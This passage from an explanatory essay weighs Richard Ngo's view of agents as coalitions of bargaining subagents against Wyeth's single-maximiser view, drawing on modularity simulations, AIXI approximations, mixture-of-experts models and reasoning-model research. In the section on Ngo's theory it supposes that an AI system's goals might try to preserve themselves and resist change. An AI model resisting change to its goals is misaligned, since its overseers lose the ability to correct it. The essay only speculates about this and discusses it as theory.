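| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The parts that make estimates for the whole animal send it out in the first case, when it should stay in, because adding their estimates counts the average gain of 2 twice. The narrow parts get every case right. Someone who saw one of them always favour going out and the other always favour staying in might well conclude that they had rival goals.

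The advantage depends on the limits of the third part. If that part could subtract 2 from the total, the parts that estimate the overall gain would do just as well. Livnat and Pippenger show only that an optimal system can contain conflict, not that it must. Their result supports Ngo's position by showing that conflict doesn't prove bad design. But the system still serves one purpose, as Wyeth would expect.

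Other models find uses for conflict or competition. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) describes brain systems that compete for a limited supply of energy. Each system knows its own needs better than the coordinator that divides the supply, so the coordinator has to arbitrate between their demands. In *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures*, animals decide which of them are dominant, and the group combines these decisions into a ranking. Conflicts of interest can make the ranking reflect fighting ability more accurately, which benefits all the animals.

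People disagree about how well this describes real brains. In *Ceaseless Reinvention Leads To Overlapping Solutions*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman calls the brain "a machine built of conflicting parts" and compares it to a representative democracy. Sceptics reply that the idea of a mind made of many agents is more popular among computer scientists than among neuroscientists. A brain can have specialised parts, but they may not behave much like agents.

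### How modules evolve

Simulations have shown two ways evolution can produce separate parts. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small circuits of logic gates that received two pairs of inputs. In one task, a circuit had to answer yes if the inputs differed in both pairs, and in another, if they differed in at least one.

When the task stayed the same, the circuits that evolved worked but had tangled connections. When two tasks alternated every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a separate part for each pair of inputs and another part that combined the results. After a switch, only the combining part had to change, so the population adapted within a few generations. Switching tasks produced modules only if the tasks shared subproblems, as these two do.

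In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that modules can evolve even if the task never changes. They evolved networks to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. Selection for accuracy alone produced tangled networks. When the researchers also selected for fewer connections, the networks became much more modular, and many handled the two halves separately. These networks were also slightly more accurate and adapted faster to new tasks.

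A module that checks whether two inputs differ has no goal in any useful sense, so neither experiment produced a coalition. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests some pressures that might produce one, including lack of time. Suppose an animal meets a predator and will learn only at the last moment whether the predator is strong or fast. If planning to fight and planning to flee each take four seconds, and the animal has five, it can't plan one after the other. Two planners working at the same time could both finish, and the animal could then use whichever plan suits the predator. Separate planners are needed only if the two plans have little in common, since otherwise one planner could do the shared work for both.

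Another suggestion is that a changing mix of needs, such as finding food and avoiding predators, favours a separate system for each. A harmful mutation would then damage only one system. The modular learners that Dulberg and colleagues tested had such a division, but their designers had built it in. *Selection processes for subagents* presents these ideas as conjectures and proposes experiments to test them. One experiment would reveal a crucial fact only to the last layer of a neural network, to see whether the earlier layers compute separate answers.

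A commenter on the essay gave a simpler argument. People can't consider every aspect of a possible future at once, so they think about one at a time. A new job may seem attractive when someone thinks about the salary and unattractive when they think about the commute. This person may only be failing to consider both aspects together, although it is natural to describe them as having two conflicting subagents. Pen and paper might be enough to settle the conflict.

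### Ngo's theory of coalitions

Ngo's *Coalitional agency* starts from the problem that goals depend on concepts, and concepts change as an agent learns. It gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven, but who becomes convinced that neither souls nor heaven exist. The believer could drop the goal or replace it with a related one, such as avoiding torture while alive. If the goal were completely fixed, they would have to keep acting on ever more convoluted reasoning about what would be best if God existed after all.

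Ngo therefore proposes to treat an agent's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves. The agent also has a general goal of making its goals simpler and more systematic, and its other goals bargain with this one over how much they change. Outside rewards affect each goal's bargaining power but don't decide the outcome. A goal that gained influence early can keep it when more sophisticated goals appear, much as Ngo's childhood goals still have influence in adulthood. On this account, an AI system might resist becoming a maximiser of one simple goal because its other goals would lose out.

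Ngo calls the theory speculative and points out several weaknesses. The goals would need some awareness of their situation. They could bargain over the agent's future only if the agent had some control over how it changes, but training may alter a neural network regardless of its goals. The agent would also have to keep promises made by an earlier, less knowledgeable version of itself. Ngo hopes that agents will see a reason to do so, since an agent that breaks its predecessors' promises can hardly expect its successors to keep its own.

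Coalitions may also undermine the modularity that makes separate parts useful. If every subagent has a say in every decision, their jobs become less distinct. Ngo compares this to the organisational decay described by the economist Robin Hanson. Giving each subagent a clear area of responsibility might prevent this. Reorganising the subagents from time to time might also prevent it, but they would have to trust whoever did it.

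The theory has no mathematical form yet. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a formal theory in which a group of agents is itself an agent of the same type as its members, and describes the lack of one as a critical gap in AI safety research. In most existing models, the members are agents but their collective decision is a different type of object, such as the result of a vote.

### Does a new concept need another subagent?

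Wyeth's disagreement with Ngo began with Ngo's remarks at a conference. Wyeth understood Ngo to be claiming that agents consist of cooperating subagents, that they need this structure to cope with domains where they must invent new concepts, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency.

An ordinary Bayesian agent begins with a complete list of hypotheses and only changes their probabilities. Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* argues that this is the wrong starting point, because people reason with models that are accurate in some respects and inaccurate in others. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which is false because the equator is about 21 kilometres further out than the poles. If "mostly true" meant "85% probable", this false conclusion would also have to be at least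 85% probable. Wentworth replied that an agent can be uncertain about what a sentence means, and that ordinary probabilities can express this. Ngo answered that vagueness is different from uncertainty, and that only uncertainty follows the laws of probability.

If useful models are partial, an agent will have several that don't fit together. Ngo thinks that forcing them into one framework takes a lot of effort and tends to lose information, just as a merger of political factions tends to neglect some of what the factions cared about. The agent therefore needs a way for one part to object to another part's plan without understanding it. If the plan is clever and convoluted, the objecting part should be able to report that it can't find the flaw but that its experience suggests the plan will fail.

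Wyeth agrees that an agent may want to keep several incompatible models but sees no reason for them to fight. The objection to the clever plan can be ordinary evidence. Suppose a planner gives its plan a 95% chance of gaining 100 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an expected gain of 90. If similar plans have worked only 30% of the time when the experienced part objected, the expected result is

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40.

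A single maximiser that keeps a record of past objections will reject the plan. It doesn't need to understand the objection, and the part that objects doesn't need its own goal.

This answer works less well when the plan is the first of its kind, because there is no record to consult. The agent must then judge how much the objection matters, and it may do so with the same framework that made the plan look good. A part with a fixed veto could still stop the plan, but it would also block every plan that deserved to go ahead, which in the example is 30% of those that drew an objection. The part with the veto doesn't need a goal, just as a fuse doesn't need one to cut off the current, so even this kind of protection doesn't require bargaining.

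### Agents without subagents

Wyeth also gave examples of agents without subagents. A basic chess engine looks ahead through possible moves, assumes the opponent will make the best replies, and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. It has beliefs about what moves will lead to and a goal of reaching high-scoring positions, and neither results from negotiation.

MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI on an ordinary computer, is a better test because it starts without knowing the rules of its games. It predicts what will happen next from recent history, simulates many possible futures, and chooses the action with the highest average reward. Wyeth points out that it learned a wide variety of games with very little adjustment.

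Its method of prediction, *context tree weighting*, combines many rival models without giving any of them a goal. Each model is a tree that determines which recent bits matter for predicting the next one. There are 26 such trees for histories of up to three bits, and 458,330 for histories of up to five. The program combines the predictions of all of them without listing them, and weights each tree by how simple it is and how well it has predicted so far. Because the trees share most of their branches, the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to the length of the history.

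These models are all of the same kind, though. Each predicts the next bit from the last few, so combining them is easy. Ngo is concerned with models that describe the world in different terms, such as an engineer's and a lawyer's views of the same bridge. MC-AIXI-CTW disproves the claim that every agent needs subagents, but its games are too simple to show how an agent should combine such models.

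Wyeth also objected that a theory in which every agent consists of smaller agents seems to go on forever. Ngo replied that the division ends with parts whose tasks are too narrow to require new concepts. A part that picks up cups might have a utility of 1 if it is holding the cup within a second, 0 if it isn't, and −10 if it has knocked the cup over. This part is a small utility maximiser, and it will reach for a cup only if it is more than ten times as likely to pick it up as to knock it over. Unlike the maximisers in most arguments about AI, it optimises only for the next second.

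Ngo had also mentioned that animals consist of cells, each of which resembles an agent. Wyeth answered that cells are small so that they can take in enough food and get rid of waste, not for robustness. Doubling a cell's width multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, which halves its surface per unit of volume. Computers have no such limit, and their transistors aren't agents. Larger parts of an animal also don't always look more like agents than the smaller parts inside them. A kidney, for example, looks less like an agent than a cell does. Wyeth thinks even a true colony such as the man o' war is best understood as one agent.

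Wyeth finds the theory interesting only if the subagents are more than components, meaning that they are large enough for their compromises to determine what the whole agent does. The resulting behaviour should then differ noticeably from that of an expected utility maximiser.

### Where the two views meet

Coalitions and AIXI-like agents would behave alike only if they planned extremely well. Ngo illustrates the level required with the chess engine Stockfish, which will make moves that break every rule of thumb because it has calculated far enough ahead to justify confidence in them. An agent that could plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess would not need a part that objects to plans for breaking general rules. Ngo thinks this level of planning is well beyond superintelligence, and adds that even Stockfish has been vulnerable to engines based on neural networks.

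Wyeth then asked whether coalitions were just a way of building something that acts approximately like an agent with beliefs and a goal. If so, Wyeth would find the theory quite plausible. Ngo said no, because the standard model of such an agent can't learn new concepts, and until it can, nobody knows what "approximately" means here.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that animals and trained networks act on many influences that depend on context, and that an agent with changeable values wouldn't choose to become a maximiser of one fixed utility function. A commenter replied that such agents could still build one, for example by putting a capable system in a loop that scores plans by a fixed rule and carries out the best. The commenter added that the result might be inefficient and, for most goals, a very bad idea. Another reply was that agents may gradually remove the conflicts between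 their values without merging them into one utility function.

### Wyeth's second thoughts

Wyeth later became less confident in the Bayesian side of the argument. The guarantees for Bayesian agents usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this assumption is a problem for an agent that is part of the world. AIXI can consider every computable environment only because it stands outside them and is itself uncomputable. A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold a complete model of its surroundings. Wyeth now doubts that such an agent's hypotheses ever include the exact truth. A limit on computing time also seems to rule out a mixture of all the hypotheses that the agent could run.

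A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number. After 100 tosses, there is a better than one in three chance that heads and tails differ by at least ten. A difference of ten gives odds of

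(7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1.

The agent will therefore often be almost certain of something false, and further tosses can make it just as certain of the opposite. Adding a third hypothesis would solve the problem here, but an agent in a complicated world can't add every hypothesis it might need.

Wyeth now regards Bayesian updating as one especially principled way to combine experts' advice, and sees merit in methods whose experts have opinions on only some questions. The extreme case is *Garrabrant induction*, in which the agent's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. The traders are simple programs, and each can limit its bets to statements where it has found a pattern.

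These traders look rather like subagents, since each tries to make money at the others' expense. But the market determines only the agent's beliefs, and the agent can use those beliefs to pursue a single goal. Ngo and others would extend the idea to what the agent wants, because partial patterns could support conflicting desires just as they support conflicting predictions. Wyeth still prefers the Bayesian approach when the hypotheses can include the truth, and remains unconvinced that coalitions are the right replacement when the hypotheses can't.

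### Experts that share one goal

As evidence from machine learning, Wyeth said that the best reinforcement-learning agents are not ten agents joined together, and that *mixture-of-experts* models did not seem worthwhile. The second judgement has not held up, since most of the largest models with downloadable weights now use this design.

Such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a *router* chooses a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer with a router has 256 experts to choose from. The router picks eight and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those it scores highly. One further expert handles every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for any one token. It can therefore store far more than it uses at each step, which is the kind of saving an agent with limited computing power needs.

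The experts aren't subagents in Ngo's sense, because none has its own reward and they don't bargain with each other. Training adjusts all of them, and the router, to reduce the same error in predicting text. They also don't divide the work as their name suggests. When Mistral AI examined its model Mixtral in 2024, it found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts the router chose. The choices seemed to depend more on features such as grammar and indentation.

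Mixture-of-experts models have an exploration problem. The router tends to favour the experts that improve first, which then receive more training and improve further, while others stay almost unused. DeepSeek-V3 corrects this with a rule that lowers the routing scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. A designer can thus keep many parts in use without giving any of them a goal of being chosen.

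### Several voices in one model

More recent evidence is more favourable to Ngo. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai and colleagues argue that language models trained to reason generate something like a conversation with themselves. Compared with ordinary chat models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B more often generated questions and then answered them, changed perspective, and raised and settled disagreements. Their internal activity also included a wider range of features linked to different personalities and kinds of expertise.

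Two of the experiments altered models instead of only describing the text. In the first, the researchers took a small reasoning model and strengthened a feature that was active when a speaker in a conversation expressed surprise or realisation. The model's accuracy on a number puzzle rose from 27% to 55%. In the second, they trained a base model with rewards for accuracy, and conversational habits became more common although nothing rewarded them directly. Models that had first practised on examples of dialogue also improved faster than base models without this practice.

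This suggests that one model can reason usefully through an exchange between different points of view, and that it can learn to do so in training. But expressions of surprise such as "wait" or "oh" also mark the places where a model checks its work, and the checking might help even as a monologue. A model trained on a lot of human argument may use dialogue only because that is the easiest form in which to check its work.

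The voices also share one set of weights, and a single reward for the right answer shaped them all. They are more like the rival models that Wyeth would allow than the subagents that Ngo describes. To count as subagents by Wyeth's standard, they would need aims that last from one problem to the next and sometimes win at the expense of the right answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues looked for differences in personality and expertise, but voices can differ in these ways and still have the same aims.
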